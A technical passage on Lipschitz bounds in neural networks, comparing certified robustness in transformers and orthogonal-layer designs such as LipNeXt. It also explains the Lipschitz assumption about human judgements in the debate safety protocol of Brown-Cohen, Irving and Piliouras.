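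Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. One reason is that accurate transformers have enormous Lipschitz bounds. Newhouse and colleagues calculated a bound of 10²⁶⁴ for one such model.

Alternative forms of attention can have a small Lipschitz bound, but they probably give smaller margins than orthogonal layers with the same bound. Orthogonal layers preserve every distance, whereas attention averages tokens, which usually shrinks the differences between inputs and therefore the margins. LipNeXt takes much of its overall design from transformers but leaves out attention.

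### The Lipschitz assumption in debate

Newhouse and colleagues also mention AI safety protocols as a possible use of Lipschitz bounds, citing work on debate by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024). In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* models the task as a long computation that repeatedly uses human judgements, which may be random. When they are random, the paper assumes that the probability of the final result is a Lipschitz function of the probabilities of the individual judgements. With a constant of 10, for example, changing each of those probabilities by at most 0.01 changes the final one by at most 0.1, so small errors in estimating them do little harm. This assumption is about how the task depends on human judgements, so limiting the weights of the debating networks would not make it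 true.
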